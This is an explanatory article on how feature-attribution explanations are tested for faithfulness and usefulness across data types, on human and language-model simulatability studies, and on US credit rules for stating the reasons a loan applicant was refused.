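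Bilodeau and colleagues express the result as a test between two hypotheses, such as "slightly more income lowers the score" and "it doesn't". Tossing a coin that lands on yes 70% of the time would give the right answer in 70% of the cases where the answer is yes and 30% of the cases where it is no, and these rates add up to 100%. They prove that, in the worst case, no rule for inferring the answer from a complete and linear attribution can beat this total.

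These attributions can still be correct under the theorem. If the lender knew that the model was linear, it could divide −3 by 30 and get the correct slope of −0.1. The attribution is also right about the difference from the baseline, but it can be wrong when used to predict the effect of small changes.

The lender can answer that question directly by running the model with an income of $31,000. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this kind of brute force can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and their experiments show the problem occurring in neural networks on real data. An ordinary gradient also gives the right slope here, and the theorem doesn't cover it because gradients aren't complete.

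The theorem applies to Integrated Gradients and SHAP because both satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey, however, describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows a different impossibility result. Separate numbers for each feature can't describe even very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, while numbers for groups of features can. The loan model's joint penalty creates a similar problem, and neither attribution in the infidelity table predicts the effect of every removal. An explanation predicts them all exactly if it gives 1 point to short employment and 4 points to "high debt and a missed payment" as a group, with all 4 lost if either is removed.

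### What counts as a known answer

The evidence about which methods work differs a lot between kinds of data, partly because the known answers do.

| Data | What researchers can check against | What this leaves open | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Changes in the output, and artificial data with a known formula | Whether results for other models hold for neural networks | No clear winner, because the ranking depends on the test |
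| Text | Planted words and rules | Reasons that nobody planted | KernelSHAP is best when several words are each enough |
| Time series | Artificial series with a signal in a known place | What a network uses in real recordings | Scoring time steps or segments first helps |
| Graphs and molecules | Planted shapes, and labels set by a chemical rule | Whether the network used the whole shape | Good results on planted shapes, less certain elsewhere |
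| DNA | Inserted patterns, and laboratory measurements | Whether an error lies in the network or the explanation | Simulated mutation is exact for single letters |

### Tables

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion on 32 datasets in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026). They trained a logistic regression and two kinds of decision-tree model on each dataset, but no neural networks. From each dataset they took up to five cases per class that all three models had classified correctly, and another five that all three had misclassified.

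The table gives results for correctly classified cases. Pereira and colleagues grouped the models by accuracy, and each range runs from the lowest group average to the highest.

| Measure | LIME | KernelSHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the effects of changing features (1 is best) | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity, from removing features in order of importance (0 is best) | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
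| Average change after a small change to the input (0 is best) | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

Occlusion easily scores highest on the first measure, but Pereira and colleagues point out that the method and the measure both work by changing features and recording the effect. Selectivity is a fairer comparison, and on it the three methods never differed by more than about 0.04 within a group, so occlusion's near-perfect scores on the first measure are a poor reason to choose it.

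LIME was generally the most stable method and the least faithful. Stability alone doesn't make a method good, because an explanation that was the same for every applicant would be perfectly stable. Sometimes an explanation should change abruptly. In the loan model, short employment is the only factor that counts against an applicant with a clean record, but it matters little when an applicant has both debt and a missed payment.

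The settings may also have hurt KernelSHAP. It ran the model 200 times for each explanation, while the tables had 93 columns on average and one had 1,776. Random error from so few runs could explain much of its instability. Pereira and colleagues think LIME's narrow neighbourhood may have missed useful information about the model.

In these tests, a model's accuracy was only weakly linked to the quality of its explanations. The data seemed to matter more, and explanations of predictions on tables with many columns spread the credit over more features. A lender therefore can't take high accuracy as a sign that its network's explanations are reliable, and would need to repeat the tests on that network.

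Artificial tables allow a different check because researchers know the formula that produced the outcome. But a column can be useful to a model without being associated with the outcome. Statisticians call such a column a suppressor variable. Suppose a clinic records each patient's weight with clothes on and, in another column, the weight of the clothes. A network that predicts a disease from body weight should subtract the second from the first, even though the weight of the clothes has nothing to do with the disease.

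Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients, LRP and counterfactuals all give importance to columns that the network uses but that are not associated with the outcome, such as the recorded weight of a patient's clothes. They include removal tests in the same list, so a removal test would not reveal the problem. A doctor who read the explanation as a list of risk factors would be misled. But the explanation describes the network correctly, because changing the clothes' recorded weight does change the prediction. A benchmark that counts credit as correct only for columns associated with the outcome would mark a faithful explanation as wrong.

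### Text

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) planted rules in the models' instructions instead of their training data. These models return a probability for each possible answer in one pass, without generating text. Each case contained a routine medical note and a rule such as "classify this as immediate if it contains 'velvet' or 'cobalt'". The rule makes no medical sense, so a model that follows it must be using those words.

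The table shows the share of code words that each method ranked at the top in cases where the model obeyed the rule. It combines results from four models with 0.8 to 9 billion weights.

| Rule | Cases | Occlusion | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 22 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two words is enough | 28 | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three words is enough | 28 | 64% | 57% | 100% |
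| Both of two words are needed | 26 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| One code word and one decoy | 24 | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Occlusion does worst when several code words are present and any one is enough for the prediction, as with "superb" and "excellent" in the earlier film review. It still finds many of the words because removing one lowers the probability slightly, for example from 0.999 to 0.97. KernelSHAP removes words in groups, so some of its runs remove all the code words at once. LIME also removes groups, but when any of three words was enough, it found only 57% of them, compared with 41% for a random ranking. Removing words in groups helps, but the weighting of those groups evidently matters too.

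KernelSHAP isn't the best method for every text. Delaunay also tested the smallest model on 300 artificial emergency notes with planted signs of illness, such as very low blood pressure. In the notes the model classified correctly, 55% to 56% of occlusion's top words fell in the planted sentences, compared with 50% to 52% for LIME, about 48% for KernelSHAP and about 33% for a random ranking. Most notes contained only one or two signs, so removing a key word often had a clear effect. The planted sentences are also a weaker standard here, because a model with some medical knowledge may have good reason to use other words.

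Delaunay's removal tests show how much the treatment of missing words matters. The table gives comprehensiveness for the smallest model on language inference.

| Method | Words deleted | Words replaced by a placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.591 | 0.526 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.584 |
| Random ranking | 0.195 | 0.297 |

Hiding random words does more damage when they are replaced with placeholders, while hiding important words does less. The model probably reacts to the placeholder itself, which makes good explanations harder to tell from bad ones. Comparing comprehensiveness scores from two papers therefore requires knowing how words were removed in each.

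An explanation can list the right words without showing the rule that combines them. KernelSHAP gives two code words equal credit whether either is enough or both are necessary, just as the loan model and its additive counterpart have the same Shapley values. Delaunay therefore measured interactions between pairs of words. With two code words, this method identified the "either" rule in 82% of cases using probabilities and in all cases using log-odds (the score before conversion to a probability). With three code words, the rates were 57% and 89%. Probabilities did slightly better on the "both" rule, at 100% against 92%. Log-odds do better on the "either" rule because one code word can saturate the probability, which hides the effect of a second.

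The experiment has limits. Delaunay's paper is a single-author preprint, the groups of cases are small, and the rules appear openly in the instructions. A bias that a model learned from millions of training texts may be much harder to find than the word "velvet".

### Time series

In 2020, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues built an early benchmark from artificial time series in which they knew which variables carried a signal and when. They applied a range of gradient and removal methods to recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers. The methods generally did not find the signal reliably. They often found the right time but the wrong variable. With hospital data, for instance, a method might correctly highlight the fifth hour but mark every measurement from that hour as important, when only the patient's temperature had changed.

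The proposed remedy first measures how much each time step matters, then how much each variable matters within the important steps, and multiplies the two scores. This substantially improved the explanations.

Single time steps are often the wrong unit for an explanation, because one reading from a heart trace means little without its neighbours. ShapeX (2025) learns short characteristic shapes from the data, uses them to divide the series into segments, and calculates a Shapley value for each segment. Its developers report that it finds the relevant stretches better than earlier methods on artificial and real data. The explanation can still mislead if the segments don't match what the network uses. For example, a network may rely on the average level of the whole series rather than on any particular shape.

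Changing the tests has also changed how methods rank. The TIMING paper points out that many tests remove all of the most important time steps together. If one reading adds 3 to the model's output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, and a method that correctly found them gets no credit. Removing the readings one at a time and adding up the sizes of the changes gives 6. Under measures of this kind, ordinary Integrated Gradients outperformed several newer methods that had seemed better. Researchers have little besides removal tests for real recordings, so an analyst who reads that a new method is the most faithful should check which test the claim is based on.

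### Graphs and molecules

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, such as people and their friendships or atoms and their bonds. GNNExplainer, which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for a small part of the graph that is enough for the network's prediction. It searches for a subgraph G′ and a selection of node features X′ that maximize

H(Y) − H(Y | G′, X′)

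where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the prediction Y, and the other term is the uncertainty that remains if the network receives only the selected parts. In practice, the method gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. Because it looks for parts that preserve the prediction, it has a built-in advantage on tests of sufficiency.

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on artificial graphs with planted shapes. In one graph, they attached five-node "houses" to a random network and trained a classifier to recognize each node's place in a house. The edges of the house were the expected explanation, and GNNExplainer identified them more accurately than gradients or attention weights did.

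But a classifier may not need every edge of the house. If it can recognize a roof from two edges, a faithful explanation contains only those two, and the benchmark counts the house's other edges as missed. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer raised this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). Researchers can reduce the problem by designing tasks that require every part of the shape, but they then have to check that the trained network uses all of it.

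For molecules, a chemical rule can supply a known answer to check explanations against. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020) labelled molecules according to whether they contained particular groups of atoms, so they knew which atoms determined each label. Explanations of a network that predicts whether a drug is toxic often can't be checked this way, because chemists don't know exactly which atoms are responsible.

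Removal is also difficult for graphs, because deleting an atom can leave a molecule that can't exist. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study of graph networks that recommends adjusting the settings of faithfulness measures to suit the task. The study also questions whether faithfulness is always a sensible design goal for these networks.

### DNA

DNA is better suited to removal tests than other data because a missing letter needs no blank value. Researchers can replace it with each of the other three letters and record

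effect = f(sequence with the new letter) − f(original sequence)

Simulated mutation, or in silico mutagenesis, changes each letter of a DNA sequence to each of the three other letters, one change at a time, and measures how the network's prediction changes. For a sequence of 200 letters, this produces 600 altered sequences. Each is ordinary DNA, though it may not occur in nature, so the network receives no placeholders or values halfway between letters.

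Researchers can make the same changes in real DNA. Kircher, Xiong and colleagues (2019) measured the effects of more than 30,000 single-letter changes in 20 disease-linked stretches of DNA that control gene activity. If a network's simulated effects match such measurements, the network has probably learned something true about biology.

A mismatch is harder to interpret. Suppose changing one letter raises the network's prediction by 2 but lowers the real activity by 1. Simulated mutation gives +2, which is faithful to the network even though the network is wrong. Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023) found that networks that predict gene activity from DNA often mispredicted whether a genetic difference between people would raise or lower a gene's activity. Laboratory measurements therefore test the network, and they test the explanation only where the network is already known to be accurate.

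Researchers can test the faithfulness of a faster method such as DeepLIFT by comparing it with simulated mutations, which give the exact effect of changing a single letter on the model's prediction. Single-letter mutations are less informative when a sequence contains two copies of a binding pattern and either is enough for the prediction. Testing every pair of letters would reveal some of these cases, but a 200-letter sequence would require 179,100 altered versions, and disabling both copies may take more than two changes.

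## Whether explanations help people predict the model

The refused applicant's Shapley values were 2 for high debt, 2 for the missed payment and 1 for short employment. A friend with the same debt and time in work but no missed payments might add 2 and 1 to the baseline score of −2 and expect a refusal. The model would approve the friend's loan, so this prediction would be wrong even though the explanation was correct for the first application.

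Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats an explanation's utility, which is whether it helps people achieve their goals, as separate from its faithfulness and plausibility. One common test of utility is simulatability, or how well a person can predict the model's output on new inputs. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output after an edit to that input. The friend faces a counterfactual test, because the friend's application is the first one with the missed payment removed. In both cases,

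benefit = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

An explanation can improve people's predictions of a model's output without helping them understand how the model works. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used four controls to prevent this and reported that no earlier study had combined them.

The researchers tested people on different cases from the ones they had explained, because a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability and would reveal the answer. They also measured how well people predicted the model after studying the same examples without explanations, since people can learn a lot just from seeing a model's decisions.

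The other two controls concern which test cases people see and whether they can skip any. The film review network was right 81% of the time, so someone who judged every review correctly would match it 81% of the time without knowing anything about the network. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test cases so that the network was wrong on half of them, which cuts this strategy's success rate to 50%. They also required an answer for every case, because if people could skip cases, a rule that covered only a few would look more useful than it was.

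In the counterfactual tests, the explanations covered only the original input, and about half of the edits changed the prediction. An explanation can still reveal the answer if it describes the same edit. For example, someone told "You would have been approved without the missed payment" can correctly predict the effect of removing the missed payment without knowing what clearing the debt would do.

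### Five methods and 32 students

Hase and Bansal used one neural network to judge film reviews and another to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. They compared LIME, anchors, a prototype network, a decision boundary method that shows a series of edits that reverse the prediction, and a combination of all four. Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics completed a total of 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses.

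In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases without looking back. The student then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, students could still see the explanations while making their second round of predictions.

Before seeing explanations, the students were right 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on census records. The table gives the change in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The first two columns of results and the last two divide the same responses in different ways.

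| Method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| All four combined | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

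Only two of these results are statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on census records by 11.25 points (p = .014), and prototypes raised it in counterfactual tests by 9.53 points (p = .032). No method clearly helped on text.

The groups were very small, with about four tests for each combination of method and dataset. LIME's benefit on census records could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. With 20 comparisons, about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped. The students also saw the examples twice, which may have helped them, and no group saw them twice without explanations. The two positive results are therefore promising but need repeating. The other results don't show that the methods are useless, since the effect of the combined explanations on film reviews could have been anything from a 15-point gain to a 7-point loss.

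LIME may have done better on census records because every record has the same columns, so a student who learns how education affects one prediction can apply that to the next. The important words in one review, by contrast, may never appear in another. Prototypes may have helped only in counterfactual tests because the students could look at them while answering. Some students said they found it hard in the forward tests to remember what they had learned.

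One film review shows how an explanation can fail. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the network classified it as negative. The anchor for the original review was "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the edited version. LIME gave each of its five words a weight below 0.04, which gave people little reason to expect the edit to reverse the prediction. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after people saw explanations.

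### Explanations that people like

The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the network made its prediction. LIME and the combined explanations got the highest average ratings on both datasets, although the combined explanations brought no clear benefit. In the counterfactual tests, Hase and Bansal estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 on census records. The study found no evidence that ratings are related to usefulness, though they may be.

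Preferences can also depend on how researchers ask about them. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) turned SHAP values for random forests (collections of decision trees) into short texts. Some of the models used the most informative columns, while others used columns that were both informative and easy to understand. When 60 people compared the texts side by side, they chose the ones with easier columns in 185 of 300 cases for phone customers and 200 of 300 for medical records. Another 59 people rated the texts separately on a scale from 10 to 50, and the averages differed by 1.0 and 0.1 points, which was not significant. The study did not test whether either group understood the model.

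Popular explanations can be useful too. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Martens and others that used a language model to turn SHAP values into stories. In 93% of cases, general users found the stories more convincing than the SHAP output alone, and their measured understanding of the model's reasoning tended to improve greatly. But the stories didn't affect how often the users' own decisions agreed with the model's.

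### Following the model when it is wrong

Someone who can predict a model may still make poor decisions with its help. The main risk is over-reliance, or following the model when it is wrong. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to judge either whether someone earned above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw GPT-4o's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

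Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = .44), but the explanations affected how often people followed the prediction (p = .03). Marusich and colleagues found signs that people relied more on GPT-4o's predictions both when they were right and when they were wrong, even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been correct. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may also have made people slower and worse at telling good predictions from bad ones.

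An explanation's effect may depend on the reader's experience with AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI's suggestion differed from a person's first choice. When the suggestion was wrong and came with a text explanation, people without AI experience switched to it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. Bar charts misled experienced people most often, at 59.0%. A lender that tested its explanations only on its data scientists could therefore miss how those explanations affect loan officers.

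Giving people something to check may help. In Warren's fact-checking experiment (*Show me the evidence*, 2026), participants looked at the underlying evidence less often when they had an explanation in ordinary sentences, but they returned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that connect a chatbot's claims to the analysis behind them. Compared with no explanation, the citations tended to make correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims less accurate.

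A loan officer could use such a link to check whether the applicant missed a payment. But even a perfect record wouldn't show whether the model had used that information.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to replace the participants with language models. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 models on adaptations of five human studies. They don't expect a model to get the same scores as people, only to put the explanations in the same order. This is guaranteed if

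|e₁ − e₂| < |m₁ − m₂|

where m₁ and m₂ are people's average scores with two kinds of explanation, and e₁ and e₂ are the amounts by which the model's scores differ from them.

In one of the human studies, people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol levels. They were right 63.6% of the time after training with counterfactual explanations and 59.0% without explanations, a gap of 4.6 points. If a language model scores 10 points higher than people with explanations and 8 points higher without them, its errors differ by only 2 points, and its score is still higher with explanations. If it scores 2 points higher than people with explanations and 8 points higher without them, its scores are 65.6% and 67.0%, so the order reverses.

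Explanations often differ by only a few points, so this is a danger. One experiment adapted a study in which 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a model. Twelve of the 14 language models tended to agree with the human ranking, but only 5 had a 95% interval that excluded zero agreement. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to supplement user studies, not replace them.

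In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used a language model as the judge in a counterfactual test. Three smaller models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions, GPT-5-mini saw a model's answer to the first question and predicted that model's answer to the second, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

Some explanations were attributions put into words, such as a statement that the model relied mainly on a certain sentence. Others were reasons the model itself had written. The table shows the change in the share of exactly correct predictions, in percentage points. The last column shows the results for Llama with another judge, DeepSeek-R1.

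| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 | 17.9 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 3.9 |
| Most important sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 3.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Attribution reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
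| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

Reasoning written before the answer helped most with both judges. The advantage of showing a whole sentence is less certain, because it was much smaller with the second judge. More fluent wording did not make the attributions more useful.

However, the prompts that Hong and Roth published include the questions and the first answer, but not the passage. An explanation that quotes or describes the passage therefore gives the judge information it needs to answer the second question itself, so its predictions can improve without it necessarily learning anything about the model. In one example, the question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Without an explanation, the judge predicted that the model would answer 1890. With the model's reasoning, which stated that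 the passage didn't mention the Eastern office, the judge correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

Hong and Roth also gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. The average benefit was 19.6 points, compared with 21.5 when the reasoning came from the model under test. So only about 2 points depended on whose reasoning it was, though if the three models behave similarly, this may understate how much the reasoning revealed about the model that produced it.

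### When the stand-in already knows the task

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in text classification. They asked language models to predict the outputs of classifiers that sorted texts by topic, emotion, sentiment or the writer's profession. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier was wrong on half of the test cases.

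Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's decisions, the language models matched its predictions more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Half of the predictions were wrong, so always giving the true label would have matched only 50% of them. The language models must therefore also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, probably because the same texts misled both. A language model can thus succeed by doing the task itself, even when right and wrong predictions are balanced.

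Explanations usually added only one to three points, and they generally lowered the score for one of the four language models. Their content sometimes made no difference. One method described the "dentist" class with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while another used "Dentistry" and "teeth", yet both averaged 0.712 on the group of classes that included dentists. On film reviews, the language models mostly gave the true label, even when the classifier was wrong.

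Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" should prevent this shortcut, but an explanation can then help just by revealing which real class each label stands for. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation designed to reveal only that, with no information about how the classifier worked. It beat every other concept-based method.

The language models may still have used the explanations. The benefits were clearer on a difficult emotion task, where the models couldn't rely as much on what they had learned in training. The experiments used models with at most 15 billion weights and no extended reasoning, so the exact figures may not apply to GPT-5-mini.

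They do make Hong and Roth's ranking harder to interpret. The large benefits in that ranking may mostly reflect how much each explanation helps a judge answer questions about a passage it can't see, and the ranking may not hold for people. A better test would give the judge the passage in both conditions and concentrate on questions that the models answer differently. It would measure the benefit as how much more a model's own explanation helps than one taken from another model.

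## Why explanation gaps matter in credit, medicine and hiring

A refused loan applicant is probably more interested in whether the lender made a mistake or broke the law, and what to do before applying again, than in predicting the model's other decisions. An explanation gap is the difference between the reasons an explanation gives and either the reasons behind the decision or the reasons the affected person needs. In credit and hiring, the organization that makes the decision usually also writes the explanation, so the person who receives it can hardly tell whether there is a gap.

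### Who chooses the explanation

To contest a decision, a person must show that a reason behind it was untrue, unlawful or irrelevant. Suppose a missed payment on a credit applicant's file belongs to another person with the same name. The applicant can have the file corrected, but only if they know the payment counted against them. If the notice mentions only short employment, they will check their employment record instead.

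In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are a poor safeguard when the two sides, such as a lender and a loan applicant, have opposing interests. The same decision can have several explanations, depending on the method, its settings and the baseline, and there is no agreed true explanation to compare them with. The lender makes all of these choices and has an interest in giving reasons that are hard to dispute.

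The loan model shows how much freedom this leaves. Each row below uses Shapley values to divide the score difference between the refused applicant, who scores 3, and someone the model approves.

| Approved applicant used as the baseline | Baseline score | High debt | Missed payment | Short employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No problems | −2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Short employment only | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
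| High debt and short employment | −1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Missed payment and short employment | −1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows are correct, but if the lender uses the last one, its explanation lists only the debt, and the applicant never learns that the mistaken payment record mattered. This can happen without anyone lying, for example if a team tries several baselines and keeps the one that leads to the fewest complaints. A lender could also build a model that deceives the explanation method, as Slack and colleagues did, but choosing a convenient baseline is much easier.

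The argument is strongest against explanations that rank features or assign each one a share of the prediction. It is weaker against a claim such as "You would have been approved without the missed payment", because anyone with access to the model can run it to check whether the claim is true. The applicant doesn't have that access, so even a checkable explanation protects them only if a regulator, court or auditor can check it.

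### People give unreliable reasons too

Loan officers also refuse applicants for reasons they don't state, and sometimes for reasons they aren't aware of. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their choices by citing plausible causes that didn't affect those choices. Expecting more from a neural network may therefore seem unfair.

United States credit law applies the same standard to refusals by people and by models. When a person judges an application, the reasons given for refusing it must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed. This requirement appears in *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official interpretation of the credit rules by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for them. If a model passes an application and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the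 officer's review.

A model's reasons are also easier to test. The lender can change one entry in an application and run the model again, whereas a loan officer who sees the same application twice will remember the first decision. A lender may use one model for hundreds of thousands of applications, so a fault in it can affect far more people than one officer's prejudice. The weakness of human reasons is a good argument for checking the reasons given for both human and model decisions, but it doesn't justify accepting false reasons from a model.

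### What a lender must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The statement of reasons, called an adverse action notice, is meant to discourage lenders from discriminating and to help applicants correct mistakes or improve their applications.

A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The lender can include its reasons in that notice or, as the CFPB's text of the regulation allows, tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them, so some applicants see no reasons unless they ask.

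The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. The official interpretation adds several requirements:

- **Accuracy.** The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored.
- **Completeness.** A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the interpretation says that more than four are unlikely to help.
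- **Surprising factors.** If the age of the applicant's car led to the refusal, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.
- **Bought-in scores.** If the lender used a credit score from another company, a separate law requires it to disclose the main factors that lowered that score. Doing so doesn't replace the lender's own reasons for refusing the loan.

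The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. This matters little when the direction of the effect is obvious. But if a model scores medium lengths of employment higher than long ones, an applicant who reads "length of employment" could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

### The withdrawn circulars

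The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains how these duties apply to machine learning. It says that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In practice, a lender can't lawfully use a model to refuse people unless it can explain the model's refusals.

Circular 2023-03, published in the Federal Register (2024), warned lenders against ticking the nearest box on the CFPB's sample checklist when it doesn't match the real reason. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably be unacceptable, even if the lender believes that profession predicts income. Similarly, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to be more specific than "purchasing history",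 and might need to name the type of shop or the goods.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency says that the withdrawal is not necessarily final, but also that it is reducing its enforcement to what statutes require. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which publishes legal guides for consumer lawyers, points out that the statute, the regulation and the official interpretation remain unchanged.

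The circulars never had the force of law, so withdrawing them changed lenders' legal duties less than it might seem. Under Regulation B, a lender still can't just check the closest factor on the form if it didn't use that factor. The chance that the CFPB will act against a lender for vague notices has probably fallen more than the standard has weakened. State authorities and other federal agencies can still enforce consumer credit laws, and applicants can sue under some of them.

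The amended Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July 2026 according to the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), no longer recognizes discrimination claims based only on a rule's unequal effects. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the duty to give reasons is unaffected. But the National Law Review reports that a neutral-looking factor now violates the regulation only if it acts as a proxy for a characteristic such as race and someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis.

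This makes the lender's actual reasons more important as evidence, but the notice isn't designed to supply all of it. A lender could truthfully list "type of shops used" without the applicant learning that the factor was a proxy for race, or why the lender chose it.

### Writing the notice

The official interpretation allows a lender to select reasons by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average for either people who only just passed or all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average. Any other method that gives substantially similar results is also acceptable.

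Both methods assume that every factor has its own score. The loan network doesn't score debt and missed payments separately, but the additive model 2A + 2B + C − 3.5 does, and it makes the same eight decisions. High scores are bad in this model, so the lender looks for the factors where the applicant scores furthest above average.

Suppose everyone who only just passed has short employment, and half of them also have high debt while the other half have a missed payment. Suppose also that the lender attracts mostly people with credit problems, so 90% of all applicants have high debt, 90% have a missed payment and 10% have short employment.

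| | High debt | Missed payment | Short employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant's points | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average among people who only just passed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average among all applicants | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The comparison with people who only just passed gives the correct reasons for the refusal, high debt and the missed payment. The comparison with all applicants puts short employment first, although employment length never changes any of this model's decisions. A notice that gave only short employment as the reason would look compliant, because the model did score that factor and the lender chose it with an accepted method, but it would hide both factors that led to the refusal. The model in this example is completely readable, so a readable model doesn't by itself guarantee an honest notice.

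The wording can also go wrong. The sample form has a box for excessive obligations in relation to income. If the model scores the amount of debt and ignores income, that box is close but inaccurate, and the lender should write "amount of debt" in the space for other reasons. A good notice for this applicant would therefore give two reasons:

- amount of debt
- missed payment

Even with this notice, the applicant doesn't learn that the two factors counted only in combination, or that resolving either one would have led to approval. The regulation doesn't require the lender to explain this, though one more sentence would be enough.

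### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

For a model that does have combined effects, the lender needs a way to divide them. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for this, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct it as follows:

1. Group related columns into factors that an applicant would understand. For example, several measures of past borrowing become "credit history".
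2. Choose a reference profile that the model approves.
3. Calculate each factor's Shapley value for the log-odds of default, with the reference profile as the baseline.
4. Name the k factors with the largest Shapley values.

For the loan model, the procedure correctly identifies high debt and the missed payment when the all-zero applicant is the reference and two reasons are allowed.

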